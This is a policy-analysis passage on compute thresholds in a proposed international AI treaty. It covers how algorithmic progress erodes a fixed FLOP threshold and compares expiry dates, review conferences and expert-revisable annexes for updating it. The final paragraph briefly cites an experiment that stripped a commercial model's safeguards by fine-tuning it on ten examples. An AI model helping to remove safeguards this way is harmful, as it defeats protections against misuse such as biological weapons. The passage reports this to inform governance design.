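Suppose a treaty takes effect in January 2027 and requires inspection of every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, because tests suggest that a model needs about that much computation before it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Better algorithms then reduce the computation needed by two-thirds a year, close to the pace that the research institute Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. By January 2028 a developer needs 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same ability, and by January 2030 only 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is less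 than 4% of the threshold, so the treaty would not require an inspection.

The proposals disagree even about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise, so that the rules continue to cover only a few of the largest models. Scholefield and colleagues report that others expect it to fall as algorithms improve. Drafters would have to choose between a rising threshold, which would keep the rules focused on the leading companies, and a falling one, which would keep them applied to any model that poses a given level of danger. A treaty against biological weapons would need a falling threshold.

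They could then choose among three devices for changing the number.

| Device | If governments agree | If they deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | They sign a new treaty with a new threshold | The treaty lapses |
| Review conference | They adopt a new threshold | 10²⁶ remains and catches less each year |
| Technical annex that an expert panel can revise | The panel's new threshold takes effect | It still takes effect, unless enough states object in time |

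The annex is the best way to keep the threshold up to date. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty has states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, but Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months, which is too often for diplomats to do it. There are precedents for delegating the job. Technical amendments to the main treaty on safety at sea normally take effect on a set date unless more than a third of its parties object. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without passing a new law.

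*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests running a broad set of ability tests on new models to decide when to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP matched the scores of an earlier one trained with 10²⁶, the panel would lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁵, or further to allow for errors in the tests.

Governments may refuse to let experts tighten a treaty without their consent. Reagan objected to the seabed convention partly because amendments could bind the United States without its approval. The drafters could set a floor, say 10²⁴, and require a new agreement before the panel could lower the threshold any further. If the panel cut the threshold by two-thirds each year, it would reach that floor in a little over four years.

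No threshold would catch every dangerous change to a model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because inspectors would then have to check every small business that adapts a model. The treaty would need a different kind of rule, such as a duty on whoever releases or hosts a model, and governments would have to negotiate it at a review conference.
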